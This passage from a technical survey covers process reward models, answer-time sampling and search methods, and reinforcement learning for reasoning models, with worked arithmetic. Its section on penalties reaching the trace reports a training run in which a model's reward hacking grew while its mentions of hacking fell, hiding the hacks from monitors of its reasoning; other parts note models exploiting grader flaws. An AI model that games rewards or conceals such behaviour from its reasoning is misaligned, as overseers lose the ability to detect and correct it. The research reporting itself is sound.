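In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, which a model based on GPT-4 generated for 12,000 problems from MATH. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral (correct, but not progress towards a solution) and stopped at the first negative one. To get enough problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test questions into the training data, and the remaining 500 became MATH-500.

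A grader learns little from labels on obviously bad solutions. The researchers therefore mostly had people label solutions that reached the wrong answer but that the current grader rated highly, since the grader must have misjudged at least one step in each. In smaller experiments, they estimated that one label chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the process grader picked a correct one for 78.2% of MATH-500. The outcome grader did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process grader's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts its advantage over the outcome grader at about 8%. The same ranking held overall on recent exams that the model could not have seen in pretraining, with 100 solutions per problem:

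| Exam | Problems | Majority voting | Outcome grader | Process grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On the three AP exams, the outcome grader did worse than counting votes. The samples are small, though, so the process grader's lead over voting in calculus is only three problems.

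The main comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two graders were trained on different solutions. The outcome grader had more than ten times as many, while the process grader had ones chosen to be difficult. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using the large process grader in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. The researchers also tried outcome labels from the large grader, which marked a solution correct only if every step passed. These worked better than labels based on the final answer, but not as well as step labels. So part of the benefit comes from not rewarding correct answers reached through faulty steps, and the rest from showing the grader where the error is.

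This may also explain why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference. In the smaller experiments, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only with more data.

The large process grader still missed subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up the same. The grader accepted a solution that counted five favourable outcomes out of 30 and answered 1/6. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him when he picks one to return, so the answer is 1/3.

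### Step labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, a method from Wang and colleagues, labels solution steps without human annotation. It defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, a second model (the "completer") completes the solution from that point several times, and a program checks the answers. If three of eight completions are right, the hard estimate labels the step 1, because at least one succeeded, and the soft estimate labels it 3/8. If none succeeds, both estimates are 0.

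On 160 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, hard estimates from four continuations were right 86% of the time. More continuations made them less accurate. If a faulty step leaves a 10% chance that a continuation recovers or gets lucky, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, with four continuations, and 57% with eight. With enough attempts, almost any step would pass. Soft estimates don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew. But they can underrate good steps on hard questions, because a weak completer may fail even from a good step. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference between graders trained on the two kinds of label and used hard ones for convenience. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains its grader to predict the percentages directly.

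When selecting from 256 DeepSeek-67B solutions per problem, the Math-Shepherd grader reached 93.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 92.6% for an outcome grader and 88.2% for majority voting. On MATH-500, the figures were 47.0%, 45.3% and 45.4%. For all three models tested, the advantage over the outcome grader was larger on MATH-500, the harder benchmark, which fits the contrast between the earlier studies. Math-Shepherd's labels also produced a better grader for open models on MATH than PRM800K's did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Math-Shepherd having four times as much data and to PRM800K using solutions from GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models.

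They also used the grader for reinforcement learning, with a reward after each step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while a single reward from an outcome grader raised it to 31.3%. But the grader had been trained on solutions from weaker models. When it was used to choose among the improved model's solutions on MATH-500, accuracy was 41.1%, below the 42.3% from majority voting.

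Producing the labels also takes a lot of computation. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 more full or partial solutions.

### Step scores from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get step scores from a grader that learns only from final answers. They use an ordinary language model as the grader and define its reward for a response *y* as

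*r*(*y*) = β log [ π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ],

where π(*y*) is the probability that the grader gives to the text, π_ref(*y*) is the probability under the model it started from, and β is a constant (0.05 in their experiments). Training makes this reward high for right solutions and low for wrong ones.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and each step's tokens contribute part of that sum. A step that is twice as likely under the grader as under the original model gets a reward of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035, and a step that is a quarter as likely gets about −0.069.

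To see why these parts can serve as step scores, add up the rewards through step *t* and call the total *q*ₜ. Yuan and colleagues prove that

*q*ₜ = β log E[ exp(*r*(*y*)/β) ],

where the average runs over all the ways the original model might finish the solution. The proof is short. By definition, exp(*r*(*y*)/β) is the ratio π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*), which splits into a ratio for the text so far and one for the rest. Averaged over the original model's continuations, the second ratio is the sum of π_ref × π/π_ref, which is the sum of π, which is 1. Only the ratio for the text so far remains. The total *q*ₜ is therefore a kind of average of future rewards. It lies between the ordinary average, which corresponds to Math-Shepherd's soft estimate, and the maximum, which corresponds to the hard one.

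This identity holds for any two language models, so how closely the scores track correctness depends on how well the grader has learned from the outcome labels. On MATH-500, three models averaged 39.1% without a grader. Choosing among 4, 16 or 64 solutions raised the average to 47.8% with the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd, and to between 45.7% and 50.4% with implicit graders trained in four different ways. One of these, at 48.4%, used 38.8 times less computation than Math-Shepherd for data and training. The original model's probabilities, with no training as a grader, gave 45.8%, so much of the gain came from ability the model already had.

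Training the implicit grader further on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not consistently improve it, though Yuan and colleagues warn that noisy labels may be the reason. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists other methods that don't use step labels, including some in which a model grades its own reasoning.

### Turning step scores into one score

To choose between solutions, a process grader's step scores have to become a single number. Take a solution whose four steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying them gives

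0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27,

while the minimum is 0.4. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right. The minimum treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step.

A solution of eight steps that each score 0.84 has a product of 0.84⁸, or about 0.25, so the four-step solution ranks higher. By the minimum, the eight-step solution ranks higher, 0.84 to 0.4. The product favours short solutions, even though a model can split the same reasoning into more or fewer steps. Some of that preference is justified, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong. With a constant error rate of 5% per step, as in a simple case from *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), only 36% of twenty-step solutions would be free of errors.

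In practice the choice has mattered little, at least for a strong grader. Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps as good or as bad. All four combinations scored between 77.4% and 78.2%, a difference of four problems. They chose the product, and Wang and colleagues used the minimum.

Weighted voting combines scores across solutions by adding up the scores for each answer. If one solution answers 127 with a score of 0.27, and two others answer 132 with scores of 0.20 and 0.15, best-of-N returns 127, but weighted voting returns 132 because its scores total 0.35. In tests by Wang and colleagues, weighted voting with the Math-Shepherd grader helped on MATH but did worse than the grader alone on GSM8K, where the grader was already very accurate. Step scores can also guide a search before a solution is finished.

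### Whether grading steps is worth it

When a twenty-step solution fails, an outcome label doesn't show which step was wrong. Lightman and colleagues think this explains most of the advantage of step labels, especially on hard problems, where nearly every attempt contains an error and marking another one wrong adds little information. A process grader can also give a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. This matters most where people rely on the reasoning, as in teaching.

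Uesato and colleagues also make a safety argument for grading steps. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its merits, the assistant would not be rewarded later for having changed their preferences. But people must be able to tell whether an action is good, which can be much harder than measuring its result.

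Labelling steps accurately is difficult even in mathematics. Annotators had to agree with the researchers' labels only 75% of the time to qualify for PRM800K, and Math-Shepherd's automatic labels were wrong on about one step in seven. Other subjects require more judgement. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many fields, separate "good" steps from "OK" ones that are correct but redundant. A step that would take extensive effort to verify counts as bad, even if it is true. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is right. When a model also searches documents, a grader has to check both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved passages support the step.

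It isn't always clear what a step is, either. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line, but reasoning models write long traces in which they try an idea, notice a mistake and go back. A wrong step that the model later corrects doesn't harm the answer, but it lowers both the product and the minimum of the step scores. *VersaPRM*'s rules partly allow for this, because a logical attempt can count as good even if it leads in the wrong direction.

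A grader's mistakes are most serious in reinforcement learning, because training pushes the model towards whatever the grader scores highly, even when the score is wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a process grader's scores can learn to exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. Cobbe and colleagues met the same problem after 400 samples, but training searches for such flaws much more intensively than picking from a fixed set does. DeepSeek cited similar problems when it left process reward models out of R1's training. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned grader with a program that checks each step against declared rules. This needs no step labels, but it works only if the steps are in a form that a program can check.

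### Newer tests and graders that reason

By 2025, testing had shown that many process graders did poorly on problems harder than those they had trained on. In ProcessBench, a test that Zheng and colleagues released in late 2024, a grader has to find the earliest wrong step in a solution. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports their main result that existing process reward models typically failed to generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. *BioPRM* (2026), which trains a step grader for laboratory protocols in biology, cites ProcessBench and a 2025 test called PRMBench as reasons to compare trained graders with prompted critics.

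A critic can write out its reasoning before it decides, while most earlier process graders produced a score immediately. GenPRM, a 2025 grader that *PRO-Step* describes, combines the two approaches by writing a rationale for each step before labeling it correct or incorrect. The rationale also identifies the error, which gives more to learn from than a score alone. *PRO-Step* trains such a grader for questions that require looking up information.

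Grading takes more computation when the grader reasons. A grader that only outputs scores can read a whole solution in one pass. One that writes 200 tokens about each of ten steps has to generate 2,000 tokens for every candidate solution, possibly more than the solution itself contains. That computation could instead generate more solutions.

### When a penalty reaches the trace

A reward that depends on the trace can also change a model's written reasoning without improving its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

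Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

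If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in vocabulary therefore greatly exaggerates any improvement, and someone monitoring the reasoning for such words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it is only one comparison. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which may have happened anyway as the model found more ways to score well.

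The same pressure is probably less harmful when a grader rewards correct steps in mathematics. A model that leaves out a necessary subtraction will often get the answer wrong, but it can take a shortcut without mentioning it. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

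## Sampling and searching at answer time, 2022 to 2024

A grader needs several solutions to choose from, and generating them takes test-time compute. Before developers trained models to write long traces, spending compute this way was the main way to raise accuracy at answer time. Parallel methods run the model many times on the same question and combine the results. Sequential methods have the model build on its own earlier attempts. Each token takes about the same compute with either method, but parallel attempts can run at the same time, while each revision has to wait for the one before it.

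### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the simplest parallel method. The model gets a chain-of-thought prompt and writes many solutions to the same question. A program then extracts the final answers and returns the most common one. If five solutions to the pen problem end in 127, 132, 127, 137 and 127, the result is 127. The method needs no grader or extra training. It works if sound solutions reach the same answer, even by different routes, while flawed ones lead to different wrong answers.

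The solutions have to differ, so the software picks each token partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides the network's score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A high temperature therefore gives unlikely tokens a better chance, while at a temperature near zero the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token.

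Wang and colleagues used the eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written and sampled 40 solutions per question. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Single solution, most likely tokens | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

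The gains varied by task. LaMDA's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 75.7% on MultiArith, while PaLM's rose only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that PaLM assigned to the solution didn't improve accuracy on GSM8K (74.1%), because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

### The chance that one of several tries is right

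Voting can succeed only if the right answer turns up among the samples. Researchers measure how often it does with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each independent try is right with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each try has a 20% chance of being correct, ten tries all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so the chance of at least one correct answer is 89%. That chance is 67% with five tries and 99% with twenty.

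The formula applies to one question at a time. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model gets one right 40% of the time and never gets the other right. Its average accuracy is 20%, but with ten tries per question it solves only about 50% of the test, because more tries don't help with the second question.

In practice *p* is unknown. The obvious estimate is to take the share of correct samples and put it into the formula, but this gives too low a figure on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, gives an unbiased estimator instead. Generate *n* samples, with *n* at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

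pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* are all wrong.

If *p* = ½ and *n* = *k* = 2, the true pass@2 is 75%. The two samples contain zero, one or two correct answers with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The obvious estimate in these cases is 0%, 75% or 100%, which averages 62.5%. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% or 100%, which averages 75%.

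Both versions assume that the samples are independent attempts at the same question. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations of coding systems that break this assumption by using *n* for the number of test cases run on a single submission.

### Where a vote ends up

With enough samples, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the pen problem, 127, 20% of the time, the wrong answer 132 in 35% of tries, and other numbers the rest of the time. At least one of ten tries is right 89% of the time, but among 1,000 votes, about 350 go to 132 and 200 to 127. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, 127 would win with the same 20%.

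Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove this for a whole test. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the fraction of questions on which the right answer is the model's most likely one, counting all the reasoning that leads to each answer. The expected gap shrinks exponentially, so voting soon stops improving. Weighted voting, which adds up grader scores, also has a limit, but it depends on each answer's average score as well as its probability. If the grader gives solutions ending in 127 an average score of 0.6 and those ending in 132 an average of 0.3, the totals are proportional to 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the right answer, 127, wins.

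More votes can even lower accuracy. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that on a question with two possible answers, adding votes without limit makes the majority answer certain to be right if *p*, the model's chance of being right on one try, is above ½, and certain to be wrong if it is below. If a model has *p* = 0.9 on half of a test's questions and 0.45 on the rest, it scores 67.5% with one answer per question, 69.9% with a vote among three, and 50% with unlimited votes. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that best-of-N isn't guaranteed to improve with more samples either, and proposes discarding rare answers before a grader ranks the rest.

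### How coverage grows

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling with up to 10,000 samples per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves (the same as pass@k). On 128 problems from MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a smaller Google model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

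The growth often followed a regular curve,

log *c* ≈ *a* *k*ᵇ,

where *c* is the coverage with *k* samples, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants, both negative. For instance, the curve through the two MATH figures above has *b* ≈ −0.54 and gives about 95% at 1,000 samples. Not every model fitted well, and some didn't improve at all. The eight Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect had seen too little code in training, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 tries.

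High coverage doesn't always mean that a model can reach the answer by reasoning. The tiny Pythia-160M had 57% coverage on MATH with 10,000 samples, up from 0.27% with one. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so lucky guesses probably account for much of this increase. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the larger Llama model's GSM8K solutions that reached the listed answer, and judged over 90% of them sound. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain that model's results on easier problems, but this check doesn't show whether Pythia was guessing.

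### Why the checker matters

For code and formal proofs, a program can check each attempt. Brown and colleagues tested the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects. The share of bugs solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt per bug to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per bug by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

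These figures count a bug as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, so the same tests both select the answer and grade it. The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same solution for 11.3% of the bugs, although removing those bugs gave similar overall results.

Without a program to check answers, most of the added coverage did not improve accuracy. On MATH, coverage rose by more than 15 points between 100 and 10,000 samples, but the largest accuracy gain from voting or a trained grader was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A vote can't find a correct answer that appears in only 1% of samples, and the grader wasn't accurate enough to pick it out. The model can also check its own answers. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* reports that random sampling and self-checking raised Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro above o1-preview, an early version of o1, on popular benchmarks.

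Even a program that checks answers can accept wrong ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when a model's answers are sampled until one passes a set of tests. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and 85% fail. The first attempt to pass is correct with probability 10/15, or 67%, no matter how many attempts are allowed, so a stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first try will always do better.

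Stroebl and colleagues checked solutions to two sets of programming problems with the standard tests, then used much more thorough tests to identify false passes, which are wrong solutions that the standard tests accept. Weaker models produced more false passes, and several could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o even if they had been sampled without limit. The researchers gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be false. When the penalty for a false pass was larger than the value of a correct solution, the best policy for some weak models was to make no attempts. Proof checkers avoid false passes because they accept only valid proofs.

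### Searching step by step

Best-of-N scores only complete solutions. A process reward model can also score unfinished ones, so a search can drop a bad start early and use the computation on other attempts. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared several such search methods in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using MATH-500 and PaLM 2-S*, a Google model. They trained the reward model on sampled continuations, much as in Math-Shepherd.

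In beam search, *N* is the number of partial solutions and *M* is the number of continuations from each one that survives. With *N* = 16 and *M* = 4, it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 different first steps.
2. The grader scores them, and the best four (*N*/*M*) survive.
3. The model writes four possible next steps for each survivor, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. Scoring and extending repeat until the solutions end, for at most 40 rounds.
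5. Weighted voting chooses among the final answers.

In lookahead search, before the grader scores a step, the model continues the solution for *k* more steps, always choosing the most likely token. The grader then scores the end of that continuation. This should make the score more accurate, but it takes as much compute as *N* × (*k* + 1) ordinary solutions. With *k* = 3 and *N* = 16, that is 64 solutions.

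Beam search did better than best-of-N when compute was limited, but its lead shrank as compute increased, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of compute. This is probably because a stronger search finds more solutions that the grader overrates. Some of the selected solutions ended with repetitive filler steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

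Wu and colleagues tried another design, REBASE, which gives every partial solution a share of the next round's continuations, with larger shares for higher scores. Using REBASE, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llemma, an open maths model, beat the 34-billion-parameter version using ordinary voting at every compute budget tested. They also tested Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that judges each step by running many trial continuations. It left many solutions unfinished, so there were fewer votes to count.

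### Revising an answer

Snell and colleagues also tested a sequential method. Asking an ordinary model to correct itself hardly works on reasoning problems, so they trained one to do it. They sampled 64 answers per question and built training examples that each showed up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. Where possible, they chose wrong answers whose text resembled the correct one, so that the model would learn to fix mistakes instead of starting again.

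At answer time, the model writes an answer and then revises it repeatedly, with its last four attempts in view. Accuracy rose gradually along the chain, even past the four revisions it had trained on. But the model had never seen a correct answer to revise in training, and it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore used voting or a grader to choose from the whole chain instead of taking the last answer. With this method, revisions did slightly better than the same number of parallel attempts.

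### Fitting the method to the question

The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the share of answers that were correct. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as it was given more compute. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. Revising suited easy questions, where a first attempt is usually nearly right, while hard questions did best with a mix of revisions and new attempts.

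No method made much progress on the hardest group, which may be because the model so rarely produced a right answer. If a model finds the right answer once in 10,000 tries, 256 tries will include it only 2.5% of the time (its pass@256), and the grader still has to recognise it.

Choosing the method by difficulty could match best-of-N with about a quarter of the samples, such as 16 instead of 64 for search. This also held when difficulty was estimated from a grader's scores instead of the known answers. But these counts leave out the 2,048 samples used for each difficulty estimate, eight times the largest search budget of 256. The result therefore shows what good allocation could save if difficulty could be estimated with little compute.

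### Thinking more or training a larger model

Snell and colleagues also asked whether extra computation at answer time could replace a model about 14 times larger. The later version of their work, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2025), includes the cost of running the grader. Pretraining takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and answering takes about 4 with the grader. A model *M* times larger costs *M* times as much for both. For the same total, the smaller model can multiply its computation per question by

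*M* + (3/2) × (*D*ₚᵣₑ / *D*ᵢₙf) × (*M* − 1),

where *D*ₚᵣₑ is the number of pretraining tokens and *D*ᵢₙf is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime.

With *M* = 14, a model that generates 8% as many tokens as it trained on can use about 258 times as much compute on each question. The factor falls to 63 at 40% and to 16 at 11 times as many tokens, because the compute saved on pretraining is spread over more questions.

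The smaller model did better on easy questions and on many of medium difficulty, especially when there were few questions to answer. The larger one did better on hard questions and when there were many questions to answer. The smaller model's relative advantage ranged from +27.8% to −37.2% with revisions and from +19.1% to −52.9% with search. The larger model gave one answer per question with no extra computation, so the comparison doesn't cover developers who can sample several times from the larger model too.

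### The replication with small Llama models

Snell and colleagues used a closed model and their own grader. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) repeated the work with public ones, testing the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 on MATH-500. The 1-billion model scored about 30% with a single answer. Voting improved results up to about 64 samples, then levelled off. Beam search with 4 solutions matched best-of-N with 16, and beam search with 16 matched best-of-N with 256. With 32 solutions, beam search brought the 1-billion model level with a single answer from the 8-billion Llama. The smaller model's best results were close to 55%.

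When one step got a high score, beam search tended to pursue only that step, which hurt results on easier problems with large budgets. Hugging Face therefore divided the search into separate trees, each keeping only its own best step. This did better than ordinary beam search with large budgets but worse with small ones. With the best method for each difficulty and budget, the 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

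These comparisons somewhat overstate the small models' ability, because those models relied on a separate grader with 8 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model matched the 8-billion-parameter one only with the help of this grader, which was trained to judge mathematics.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) replicated the main finding with other open models and reported that a model with 3 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion. The best strategy depended on the model and the grader, so a ranking of methods from one model-grader pair may not hold for another.

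### Sampling from reasoning models

Parallel sampling is still used even though models can now produce long traces. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini Deep Think, both from 2025, are premium modes that pursue several lines of reasoning on a question in parallel. One reason is speed. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared voting with making a reasoning model think for longer on MATH-500. The longer trace used fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but voting could reach that accuracy 1.6 times faster.

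*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that simple voting did better than best-of-N and sequential revision across reasoning and ordinary models, although it ran the compute-intensive sequential methods only once, so their scores are less certain. Sampling at several temperatures can also help. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling* (2025), it raised the scores of four Qwen3 models by an average of 7.3 points over sampling at a single temperature.

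Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue that results are hard to compare when papers report only a "budget". They distinguish between extending one solution, sampling complete solutions and then choosing among them, and searching over unfinished solutions. These methods can fail in different ways even when they use the same amount of computation. A model extending one solution can recover from an early mistake only by correcting it. With sampling, a right answer can be among the samples but not be chosen, and a search can drop the only partial solution that would have led to a right answer.

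Choosing among sampled responses is still a bottleneck, according to experiments in which Qwen3.6 graded 80 responses to each of 186 recent competition problems without seeing the answer key. The gpt-oss model has effort settings that control how much it thinks.

| Model | Right at least once in 80 | Right after the grader chose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% |
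| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% |

For between 8% and 16% of the problems, there was a correct response that the grader didn't select. Taking more samples didn't make up for too little thinking. A perfect checker would have scored only 72.6% with 80 low-effort responses, less than the imperfect grader scored with 80 high-effort ones, which were much more expensive.

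Sampling many responses can lower accuracy if the method of choosing among them is bad. On 120 earlier competition problems, one Qwen3 model was right 75.6% of the time with a single response. Voting among 80 responses raised this to 78.3%, but picking the one whose tokens had the highest average log probability lowered it to 65.8%, even though at least one of the 80 was right on 91.7% of the problems. All 80 were right on only 43.3%, which matters when the model must be right every time.

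Hariri and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of reproducing a result. Exact replay means getting the same responses again. Fixing the random seed doesn't always achieve this, because small differences in numerical precision or in how the hardware groups requests can change a close choice between two tokens, after which the rest of the trace may change. Distributional reproducibility means that an independent run gives a statistically compatible score. Testing this requires new responses, because recalculating the score from the old ones doesn't measure variation between runs.

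A few responses per question can be enough to rank models. Across 20 model configurations, the ranking from one response per question had an average correlation of 0.967 with the ranking from all 80 responses, and using eight raised it to 0.992.

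## Reinforcement learning on final answers: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Voting and search use the reasoning a model already produces, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model to reason differently. The model attempts questions with known answers, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the responses with correct answers more likely. STaR did a rough version of this in 2022, with one response per question. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 16 responses per question and trained for thousands of steps, and its model began writing reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. OpenAI had announced o1, a model with similar abilities, four months earlier but explained little about how it trained the model.

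### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September, along with o1-preview, an early version released for use that day. The table compares them with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. GPQA Diamond is a difficult part of the GPQA science test, and Codeforces is a programming contest website that rates competitors the way chess federations rate players.

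| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only four points, while o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o with a single answer per problem. The main text of the o1 announcement lists GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, and the appendix lists it as 9.3%.

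OpenAI also wrote that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME. That ranking is based on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached when a trained grader chose among 1,000 samples per problem. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 11.1. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored higher than the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited, though OpenAI cautioned that this doesn't make it more capable than a PhD in all respects. Its gains over GPT-4o were much larger in physics (59.5% to 92.8%) than in biology (61.6% to 69.2%).

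Two charts plot o1's AIME accuracy against computation, one for reinforcement learning and one for answering. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the computation axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain takes more computation than the last. If a tenfold increase in computation adds 20 points, the next 20 points need another tenfold increase. Earlier work on sampling had already shown that more computation at answer time could help. The training chart showed that more reinforcement learning could also raise accuracy, without a larger model or more pretraining.

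OpenAI combined this training with the older sampling methods for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It trained a version of o1 further on programming. For each of the six problems, it sampled many candidate programs and submitted the 50 that looked best. The model scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting randomly chosen candidates instead would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

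The announcement leaves out the learning algorithm, the source of the reward, the training questions and the size of the model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes the method as "large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought". OpenAI also hid the reasoning traces and showed users a model-written summary. It wanted to monitor the traces for signs of manipulation, for example, which meant not training them on company policy or user preferences. It also did not want to show users unfiltered text, and it cited competitive advantage as another reason.

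Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that OpenAI first gained confidence in scaling up this training in mid-2023, from the results of a project named RLSlow. He also says that a secondary reason for hiding the traces was to prevent distillation.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: the prompt and the rewards

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with weights anyone could download and a paper on its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the model has been "quite influential" among AI researchers.

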